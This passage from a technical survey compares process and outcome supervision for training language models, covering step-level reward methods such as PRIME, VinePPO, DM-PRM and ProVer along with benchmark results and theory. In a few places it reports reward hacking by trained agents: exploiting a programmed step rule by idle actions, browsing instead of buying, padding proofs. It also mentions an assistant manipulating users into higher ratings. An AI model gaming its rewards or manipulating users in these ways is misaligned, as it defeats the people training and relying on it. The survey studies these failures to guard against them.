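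As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers eventually automated the labeling:

1. Have the verifier analyze each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, run several checks with the meta-verification method, and accept the analysis if most of them confirm it.
3. Give the proof the lowest score that any analysis assigned, provided that enough of the accepted analyses agree on it. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, give the proof 1.
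4. Discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling completely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but it still takes a lot of computation because each label requires many written analyses.

With a large search at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, rather than the verifier. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision. Because the model used so much computation at test time, the contest scores don't isolate how much the verifier helped as a training reward.

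The verifier may identify a particular faulty line, but it gives the generator only one score for the whole proof. The system therefore has no step splitter or rule for distributing credit, though it still has a labeling pipeline, tests and a refresh schedule. If the pens problem asked for a justified solution, such a verifier could reject the subtraction of groups from pens, but the single score would penalize the correct opening line just as much.

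### What 2026 model reports disclose

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can check every problem used in reinforcement learning for correctness, so its developers did not need to train a reward model whose noise might dominate learning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning with only verifiable rewards, for models that focus on coding with tools.

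DeepSeek has recently put more effort into tasks than into new ways of assigning credit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard sequence of supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation, with no new training algorithms. DeepSeek instead built automated systems that create tasks with reference solutions and reward signals, set up environments for agents, and adjust the difficulty. It attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better data and environments. Because DeepSeek kept the training method fixed, the result shows that better tasks can produce large gains, but it doesn't show whether a PRM would also have helped.

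DeepSeek does use detailed feedback in the middle of a solution, but from a different source. For *DeepSeek-V4*, researchers first trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and programming, then combined more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The new model, called the student, writes a solution, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to those of the relevant expert. In the simpler form of this method, a token's advantage is

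$$\log \frac{\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1. Training makes the token more likely without anyone labeling a step. This feedback reflects what the expert would probably write, not whether the step is correct, so an expert that had learned the bogus pens subtraction would pass it on.

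The researchers found this simple form noisy and often unstable, so they compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This is demanding because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and the experts may have trillions of parameters. The system keeps the experts' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. It saves each expert's compact internal results instead of its full list of probabilities, and groups the training data so that a GPU holds only one expert's output layer at a time. DeepSeek is evidently willing to build complex systems to get feedback on every token, so complexity alone can't explain why it avoided PRMs.

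Learned judgments of reasoning can also be used outside training, as in one setup for testing DeepSeek-V4 on formal mathematics. The model writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them itself, and filters out those that fail. An agent then uses the remaining proofs to guide it in writing a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. A solution counts only if the formal checker accepts it, so mistakes in the learned check don't let a false proof through.

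## Getting step-level credit with fewer parts

Most of the work in a PRM pipeline goes into labeling steps and keeping the PRM up to date. Several methods give steps different credit without a separately labeled and trained PRM, and they do this in one of two ways.

Some methods use a program or a model to judge the step itself. Others use final results to estimate which steps mattered, then redistribute the outcome reward accordingly. The survey by Yang and colleagues makes a similar distinction between the source of a reward and the way the training algorithm turns it into advantages. Strictly, only judging steps is process supervision, because redistribution adds no information beyond the final results. Redistribution therefore can't penalize the bogus pens subtraction on problems with this price, however finely it divides the credit.

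### Token rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced, produces a reward for every token but needs only labels for final answers. It starts with two copies of the same language model. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen, and the other, $\pi_\phi$, becomes the reward model. The reward for token $y_t$ is

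$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token and β is 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is 0.05 × ln 1.5, or about 0.02. Adding up the token rewards gives a score for the whole solution, and training pushes this score up for right answers and down for wrong ones. PRIME's reward model is therefore an ORM whose score happens to be a sum over tokens.

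The theory comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. If r(y) is the score of a complete solution, they prove that the token rewards up to step t add up to

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

which is a kind of average over all the ways the frozen model could finish the solution. With a very large β it approaches the ordinary average, like a soft Monte Carlo label. With β near zero it approaches the score of the best possible completion, like a hard label. The model thus gets something similar to a Monte Carlo label without sampling completions. But the equation holds for any two language models, even if the reward model has learned nothing, so it doesn't show that the step scores are accurate. They are only as good as the model's predictions of final outcomes.

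In best-of-64 tests on MATH, Yuan and colleagues' reward models beat the team's own version of the Math-Shepherd PRM. The team estimates that collecting labels for that PRM takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data for the team's reward models brought no further gain.

PRIME updates the reward model throughout reinforcement learning:

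1. Sample four solutions to each problem, check the answers, and drop problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
2. Calculate the token rewards with the current reward model.
3. Train the reward model to predict the checker's verdicts on these solutions.
4. Give each token the sum of its own and later rewards, measured against the other solutions to the same problem. Add the advantage from the answer checker, and update the policy.

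Both copies start identical, so every token reward is zero at first. The rewards become informative only as the reward model learns from the policy's own solutions. Cui and colleagues tried starting from a reward model already trained on other solutions, and it did worse.

After 240 updates to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, PRIME had raised average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0%, while training with the answer checker alone had raised it to 36.9%. PRIME also needed 40% as many samples to reach the same training reward.

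PRIME removes the step splitter, the step labels and the separate PRM training stage, but it trains a second full-size network for the whole run. This can slow updates a lot, as the earlier timing comparison with GRPO showed.

Its token rewards may also be less reliable on unfamiliar text. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards of this form generalize worse than those from a model with a dedicated scoring layer, possibly because they depend more on superficial features of the wording. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes the same weakness. Continual retraining should help, since it trains the reward model on recent solutions.

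Zheng and colleagues call models like this implicit PRMs because they learn to assign step rewards without step labels. By the distinction used here, PRIME redistributes outcome rewards across steps. It could still learn to penalize the pens subtraction if the training problems included other prices.

### Fresh rollouts in place of a value network

PPO already has a value network, which is meant to assign credit within a solution. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that it does this badly. They compared its estimates with success rates measured from 256 continuations per step. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its estimates also got worse later in a solution, where the text is less like the text it was trained on.

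VinePPO replaces the network with direct measurement. From each intermediate state $s_t$, the current policy writes K fresh continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value. A step's advantage is the change in that value:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is a continuation and R is 1 if its answer is right. For the last step, the actual outcome replaces $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. If 3 of 9 continuations started before a step succeed and 6 of 9 started after it succeed, every token in the step gets an advantage of +0.33.

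This is the same measurement as in Monte Carlo labeling, but no PRM is trained on it. The algorithm uses each estimate only once, so the estimates always describe the current policy. They also can't reward text that merely looks good, because only correct answers count. As with progress rewards when the policy is its own prover, this reduces noise without changing the goal.

The researchers trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO for both models on both datasets, with larger gains on MATH. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer iterations that it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger.

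VinePPO replaces the value network with additional text generation. Sampling nine continuations from every step boundary in a 10-step solution generates about 40 times as many tokens as the solution contains. The time savings were measured on short solutions to school and competition problems, and may not hold for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Sampling from fewer boundaries would reduce the number of generated tokens but make the credit coarser.

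Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the estimates as unbiased. Zhang cautions that feeding a partial solution back into a model may not exactly reproduce the state the model was in when it wrote the text. The estimates are unbiased for continuations sampled this way, which may differ slightly from the original rollout.

### Checking steps with a program

A program can sometimes check a step directly. For example, a proof assistant such as Lean rejects the first invalid inference in a formal proof. This check needs no learned scorer, and persuasive wording can't change the result.

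Someone still has to translate the problem into a form that the program can check, and which errors the program catches depends on that translation. The program accepts 12 − 4 = 8 if the pens problem becomes plain arithmetic, but rejects it if pens, groups and dollars are separate types of quantity, because the subtraction mixes two of them. A valid proof can also contain any number of pointless lines, so rewarding each accepted line would bring back the padding problem.

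Programming allows a looser check. In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) have a model write a plan and a complete program at every step. They run each program on unit tests and measure its speed and complexity. The same model then reads the results, criticizes its approach and scores the step. The search combines this score with the measurements to decide which attempts to continue. They report that correctness improved by an average of 26.9% across five models and three benchmarks.

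The method needs no trained PRM, but it needs tests, which the model also has to write if the dataset has none. Each "step" is a full draft of the program, because half a program usually can't run. The tests check the outcome of each draft, and only the model's critique evaluates the reasoning. Yu and colleagues used the scores to search for solutions, not to train a policy, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on them would learn to exploit the critique.

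### Asking a decision model about each action

Two common tests of step-level credit for language agents are ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, introduced DM-PRM, which judges actions without training a scorer. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. The researchers send it the log of an episode and ask of each step whether it made progress towards completing the task. They then adjust the advantage for step k of attempt i as follows:

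$$A_{i,k} = A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

$A^{\text{RL}}$ is the usual advantage, p is the probability of "yes", and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores for the same task. The weight w is 1 on ALFWorld and 0.3 on WebShop. If the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, a step with a score of 0.85 gets a credit of +1.5 before weighting. The floor of 0.1 on σ addresses a problem in GRPO, where small differences between nearly identical scores are magnified. With the floor, scores of 0.96 and 0.98 get credits of about −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −1 and +1.

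With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms like those in training, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Much of the early advantage probably comes from tasks that the policy always failed. In the first iteration, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop, but the decision model could still identify useful actions in those attempts.

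The WebShop result depended on changing which steps were compared. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases get low scores and its searches get high ones. When the researchers compared all steps with one another, the agent learned to keep browsing and buy less. They fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with purchases. A team using the method on a new task would have to check for the same problem.

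Fan and colleagues also replaced the decision model with a simple programmed rule. The rule scored a step 0 if the step was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but did not help with the task. After 60 iterations, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with GRPO alone and 72.1% with the decision model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

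DM-PRM removes the need for step labels, PRM training and the GPU memory to run a PRM. Scoring the 128 episodes in an iteration took about ten seconds and cost about 12 cents, or under 20 dollars for a full run. But the researchers must rely on an outside service that they can neither inspect nor retrain, and they have to write a good question. In one short comparison, rewording the question lowered success in new rooms from 82.9% to 77.1%.

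The tricks that defeated the rule did not work on the decision model, but the longest runs lasted 150 iterations with a small policy. Because the decision model is a fixed learned scorer, a stronger policy or a longer run could still expose weaknesses in it, so the paper's title claims more than these runs show.

### Measuring only the decisive segment

A judge's opinion can also guide which steps to examine without becoming a reward. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) call their method ProVer, for "propose, verify, credit". It is unrelated to the prover used for progress rewards.

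1. **Propose:** An LLM judge compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task. It picks a segment of up to four turns that may explain the success.
2. **Verify:** The system restores the environment to its state just before the segment, and the current policy finishes the task 8 times. It does the same from just after the segment.
3. **Credit:** If the success rate is higher after the segment, the system adds the difference to the advantage of every token in it.

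If 2 of 8 continuations succeed when started before the segment and 6 of 8 succeed when started after it, the bonus is 0.5. A mistaken proposal usually wastes some computation but does little other harm, because the judge doesn't set the size of the bonus.

Jung and colleagues tested ProVer on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. Average success rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 59.4% with ProVer for a 2-billion-parameter policy, and from 60.1% to 64.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The paper gives these as relative gains of 9.91% and 7.12%, so they aren't directly comparable with DM-PRM's gains, which are in percentage points.

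Two controls make the result more convincing. Spending the same number of extra rollouts on ordinary attempts did not improve GRPO's average. Choosing segments at random was worse than using the judge in all three environments. On the search questions, 19.5% of random segments showed a positive effect, compared with 62.5% of the judge's choices. However, each score averages three evaluation runs, which don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

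Measuring one segment takes much less compute than measuring every step. For the larger policy, ProVer generated 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens than GRPO, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents per update. Updates took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search questions. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible on a live website.

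Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate at each point. If a segment has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time both before and after it, chance produces a positive difference about 40% of the time. ProVer keeps positive differences and ignores negative ones, so these errors don't cancel, and useless segments get a bonus of about 0.1 on average. It also gives no signal about bad steps, since it only adds credit to successful attempts.

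### Crediting the facts that a search agent finds

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) gets step-level credit from the group of attempts that GRPO already samples. Its agent, FactAgent, searches for documents and writes what it learns into a list of short facts, such as "James Butler hit Richard Grant". A program groups facts with the same meaning across attempts. If a fact appears in N attempts and S of those succeed, its estimated utility is

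$$\frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar P$$

where $\bar P$ is the success rate of the whole group. Suppose three of six attempts succeed, and a fact appears in four attempts, including all three successes. Its utility is 3.5/5 − 0.5 = +0.2. The added constants keep a fact that turns up once from looking perfectly reliable or completely useless.

The system adds up the utilities of the facts on the list and limits the total to between −1 and 1. Each step's reward is the change in this total. The step that records a fact gets 80% of the reward, and the search that found it gets 20%. Rewording a fact already on the list gets no reward if the program recognizes the two versions as the same.

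With a 7-billion-parameter policy, FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.5% without the step rewards. The gap was larger on questions that require combining several facts. But part of the gap may exist because FactAgent's design works poorly with outcome rewards alone. Search-R1, another agent trained only on outcomes, scored 43.2%, and ReSearch, which used Google instead of a fixed collection of documents, scored 48.0%.

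The method adds little time: updates take 231.1 seconds, compared with 225.2 for standard GRPO. It uses more GPU memory and requires the agent to record its evidence in a fixed format. Because the method relies on correlation, a useless fact that often happens to appear in successful attempts gets the same credit as one the answer depends on, and a group of six attempts is too small to distinguish the two.

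When every attempt fails, the formula gives a utility of 0.25 to a fact that only one attempt found, but about 0.07 to a fact that all six found. The agent therefore earns more for finding rare facts, although nothing in the results suggests that they help.

### The methods compared

The table leaves out the policy and the usual answer checker, which all the training methods need.

| Method | Extra networks | Extra rollouts | Labels or other inputs | Source of step credit |
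|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | A reward model in training and a frozen copy | None | Final answers | Outcomes, through a learned predictor |
| VinePPO | None, and PPO's value network goes | 9 from each step boundary | Final answers | Outcomes, measured at every step |
| Proof assistant | None | None | A formal version of the problem | Judgment of each step |
| Tests on each draft | None, as the policy writes its own critique | Several drafts per step | Unit tests | Outcomes of drafts, plus judgment |
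| DM-PRM | A hosted decision model | None | Episode outcomes and a question for each environment | Judgment of each step |
| ProVer | An LLM judge | 16 for each chosen segment | Episode outcomes | Outcomes, measured at one segment |
| Fact utility | A small model that compares facts | None | Final answers | Outcomes, through correlation |

Proof assistants and DM-PRM both provide process supervision in the strict sense. DM-PRM is the less clear-cut case because the log given to its decision model includes whether the episode succeeded, so its scores could reflect only that outcome. On ALFWorld, however, the type of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and an action with no effect scored the same in successful and failed episodes.

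PRIME, VinePPO, ProVer and fact utility all derive step-level credit from final results, including the two whose papers have "process" in their titles. ProVer uses a judge, but final results determine the size of each bonus. Relying on outcomes makes these methods harder to exploit with empty but good-sounding steps. It also means they can learn little from problems the policy always fails. PRIME and ProVer skip these problems, and VinePPO learns from them only if one of its fresh continuations succeeds.

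The two approaches can also work together. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that redistributes outcomes by comparing actions taken from identical states. When Fan and colleagues added the decision model's scores to it, the success rate rose by another 4.9 percentage points in ALFWorld's familiar rooms and 3.5 points on WebShop.

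## Measured and theoretical comparisons with outcome supervision

A fair comparison of process and outcome supervision would change only the feedback, keeping the model, problems, solutions and computation the same. Few studies manage this, because step labels usually bring extra information, such as human judgment or many more checked answers. Step labels have helped most clearly when a reward model chooses among finished solutions. It is less certain that they train a more accurate policy than a plain answer checker does.

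### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The most outcome-based version saw five worked examples and then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The simplest process-based version imitated human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because a person wrote every step. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

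To measure trace error, two people checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. The table gives the average of the error rates they found. The low end of each range counts only solutions in which both people found an error, and the high end counts those in which either did.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error, % | Trace error, % (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
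| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation, then final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Imitating human solutions and training on final answers led to similar final-answer error rates. The paper's main contrast is in reasoning (trace) error, which was 12.4% at best for training on final answers and 3.8% for the process-based method with a PRM. But those two models differ in their starting point, their training reward and the model that selected their solutions. A model trained first to imitate human solutions and then on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%, so much of the gap probably comes from the human-written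 solutions rather than the PRM.

The ranges are also wide. If an error counts only when both people saw it, the 12.4% falls to 2.1%, below the 2.6% for the model trained on ORM scores without imitation. The averages suggest that training on final answers alone leads to more faulty reasoning, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much more.

Sounder reasoning was useful in practice when the system could decline to answer. When it skipped the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell to about a fifth for the imitation model and about a third for the model trained on final answers.

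### Why an outcome reward model can learn about steps

Replacing final answers with the scores of an outcome reward model (ORM) cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the ORM was trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the ORM's predictions with human step labels. The predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched labels for whether the final answer was right, the kind used to train the ORM, only 77% of the time. The researchers suggest that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the final answer.

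In the pens problem, an ORM trained on many different prices could learn that subtracting groups from pens usually leads to a wrong answer and give that step a low score even at the one price where it leads to the right answer.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out conditions for a similar effect in a model that reads a solution R, writes a thought Z about it, and predicts whether the outcome D is right. Let Y be the true step labels and e the model's error rate. For a right-or-wrong outcome, the argument comes down to

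$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - h(e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the thought contains about the steps. H measures uncertainty in bits, and h(e) is the uncertainty that remains because the model sometimes errs. Suppose that two outcomes are equally likely without the thought (1 bit), the model errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels leaves little uncertainty about the outcome (0.1 bits). The thought must then contain at least 0.43 bits about which steps are correct.

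The guarantee disappears if the model can guess the outcome from surface features, which makes the first term small, or if faulty steps often lead to right answers, which makes the last term large. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is unusually favorable in this respect. In other domains, bad behavior can help produce a good outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into giving it higher ratings.

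Their comparison is also weak evidence of what a well-trained PRM could do. The PRM learned from 1,560 labeled solutions and started from the ORM's weights, while the ORM had 96 solutions for each training problem.

### Choosing answers to harder problems

Lightman and colleagues used far more step labels and harder problems. Their large PRM picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and its pick had the right answer for 78.2% of them. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

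Some MATH problems had probably appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers also used recent exams. Each method chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | PRM, % | ORM, % | Majority vote, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
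| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The PRM's overall lead of 9.1 points over the ORM amounts to about 21 questions. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so part of the PRM's lead on those exams is due to the ORM's weakness.

The two reward models also had different training data. The PRM learned from PRM800K, in which most solutions are wrong because the researchers had selected convincing mistakes. That data contained too few correct solutions to suit an ORM, so the researchers trained the ORM on 100 unselected solutions per problem instead. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and shared no solutions with it.

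A smaller experiment removed this difference. The researchers sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labeled every solution in three ways: the large PRM judged each step, the large PRM gave one verdict on the whole solution, and a program checked the final answer. They trained small reward models on each set of labels, with three random seeds, and had them choose among 500 solutions.

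Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Single verdicts on whole solutions from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of answer checking. These verdicts are better than answer checks because the large PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels did better still because they also show where the mistake is. This is the best evidence that the location of an error is useful in itself, although a learned model supplied the labels instead of people.

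Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage. In their own small experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when both used the same number of solutions. They also say process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a method they consider safer improves performance instead of reducing it. That conclusion applies only to choosing among solutions, since they did not train a policy.

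Automatic labels gave a smaller advantage. When Wang and colleagues had reward models choose among 256 solutions, their Monte Carlo PRM beat an ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH, depending on which of three models wrote the solutions. After they trained a policy with the PRM, the PRM still led the ORM slightly on the new policy's GSM8K solutions (88.4% to 87.6%), but on MATH it scored 41.1%, below both the ORM (41.3%) and majority voting (42.3%). They suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the stronger policy.

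### Choosing among attempts at tool use

Nath and colleagues tested reward models on 485 tasks in which an agent must combine tools such as web search and a calculator. They trained a PRM and an ORM on automatically generated data, with GPT-4o in place of human annotators, and had each choose among 30 attempts at each task. The PRM picked a correct attempt for 42.7% of tasks and the ORM for 23.9%. For an agent fine-tuned on good attempts, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points more than the ORM.

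This result depends heavily on how the PRM's step scores are combined into one. The researchers used the highest step score in each attempt. With the fine-tuned agent, using the average instead gave 25.7%, the minimum 23.7% and the product 23.1%, all far below the ORM. The researchers explain that the other rules penalize bad steps, though agents often recover from them, and that the highest score tends to fall on a late step.

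A good score on one late step is closer to a prediction of success than to a check of the whole process, so the PRM may have won because it predicted outcomes better. The researchers also compared four ways of defining and labeling steps, with results ranging from 45.7% to 60.3%, and reported the best combination on the same benchmark. The lead might be smaller on new tasks.

### Training a policy with step rewards

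Wang and colleagues used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter policies, each with rewards from either an ORM or their PRM. Both reward models started from Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy when the policy always outputs its most likely next token.

| Policy | GSM8K, ORM | GSM8K, PRM | MATH, ORM | MATH, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 70.8 | 73.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8 | 84.1 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

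The PRM did better in all four comparisons, but the gains are small and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. The PRM also learned from more checked answers, because its labels came from eight checked continuations of every step, while the ORM learned from one checked answer per solution. Some of the gain may come from those extra answers rather than from scoring steps.

An answer checker would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it makes no prediction errors on problems with known answers. Against that baseline, step rewards added less than one percentage point for most models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, one point in Cheng and colleagues', and more than seven in Setlur and colleagues', which used progress rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the largest outcome-only run discussed earlier, had no matching run with step rewards.

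### A small model with reference steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report a much larger gain over answer checking. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO with five attempts per problem. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also mixed the two:

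$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and the share of valid reasoning traces on 45 questions for the versions examined.

| Process share λ | Accuracy, % | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13 | 0.56 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 49.30 | – |
| 0.5 | 57.40 | – |
| 0.9 | 61.10 | 0.60 |
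| 1 (process only) | 63.73 | 0.22 |

The ten-point gain is too large to be an accident of which questions were in the test, but it could partly reflect luck in training, because the researchers ran each version only once. They suggest that the four-point drop at λ = 0.1 occurs because the two rewards conflict at that setting, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. If so, the ten-point gain is less certain too.

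The process reward also used worked reference solutions, unlike the outcome reward. The last reference step normally produces the final answer, so the process reward includes much of the outcome reward and adds partial credit. This partial credit can distinguish between attempts when all five reach a wrong answer. But each solution gets a single number, so GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. The experiment therefore tests partial credit from reference solutions, not credit for individual steps.

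The abstract states that process rewards improved the reasoning, but the process-only model did worse than the outcome-only model on the 45 questions. It wrote about 10 valid traces, compared with about 18. Its solutions differed more from the reference length (by 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6), and a smaller share of its steps matched the reference (0.64, compared with 0.77). The lower share of matches is odd because training had rewarded those matches. With so few questions, the difference in validity could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim.

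Comparing only the numbers in a solution is also a poor test of its reasoning. The faulty pens solution produces 4, 8 and 2, as a correct solution would, so this test would give its invalid subtraction full credit. The 90% process mixture had the most valid traces and nearly the best accuracy, so it is the most promising version to repeat with several runs and more questions.

Two studies of other kinds of reasoning reached opposite results. One of them, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), varied the weight of a process reward for matching the reasoning trace across four families of logic tasks. With the outcome reward alone, reinforcement learning lowered the model's accuracy on abductive tasks, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. A process weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent the drop.

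*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested process rewards on three model sizes and two datasets and reports that none worked. The researchers split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or special markers, then scored the steps with LLM judges, by matching intermediate values, or by the model's uncertainty. They tried these scores both separately from the outcome reward and combined with it. A plausible reward for linear algebra had to differ substantially from one for logical inference, so designing step rewards for each new subject may take considerable work.

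### When final answers are enough in theory

These experiments don't settle whether outcome supervision has an inherent disadvantage or whether current algorithms use it badly. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses this question for offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of attempts and can't make new ones. Each attempt has H steps. The data include the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision.

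The result depends on how well the data cover what a new policy would do. At each step, the policy is in some state s and takes an action a. If $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy π does this at step h, and $d_h^{\text{off}}(s,a)$ is the same probability for the policy that produced the data, the coverage number is

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

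A small coverage number means that no step the new policy takes is much rarer in the data than under that policy. The data may still lack the policy's complete attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, the state doesn't record earlier choices, and the data come from choosing at random. A policy that always takes the first option takes each of its steps twice as often as they occur in the data, so the coverage number is 2. But its full sequence of choices occurs $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often under the policy as in the data.

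Researchers had expected outcome supervision to need coverage of complete attempts, because its labels describe complete attempts. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough. They fit a step reward function $\hat r$ so that its sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. If J(π) is the true average total for a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

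$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of attempts, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and ≲ leaves out a constant. Halving this bound takes four times as many attempts. Keeping it fixed when the number of steps doubles takes eight times as many.

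The result gives a simple way to convert outcome data into step-labeled data. The learner splits the attempts into two halves, fits step rewards on the first, and uses them to label the steps in the second. Any offline process-supervision algorithm can then run on the labeled half. In this sense, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in H.

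### Why errors in the step rewards cancel

A reward function can predict every total correctly while getting the individual steps wrong. Suppose every attempt passes through the same halfway state, with two possible openings before it and two possible endings after it. The fitted function could overrate the first opening by 0.3 if it also underrates both endings by 0.3. It must then overrate the second opening by 0.3 too, or its totals for attempts that begin that way would be wrong. The errors therefore cancel for any combination of opening and ending that a new policy produces.

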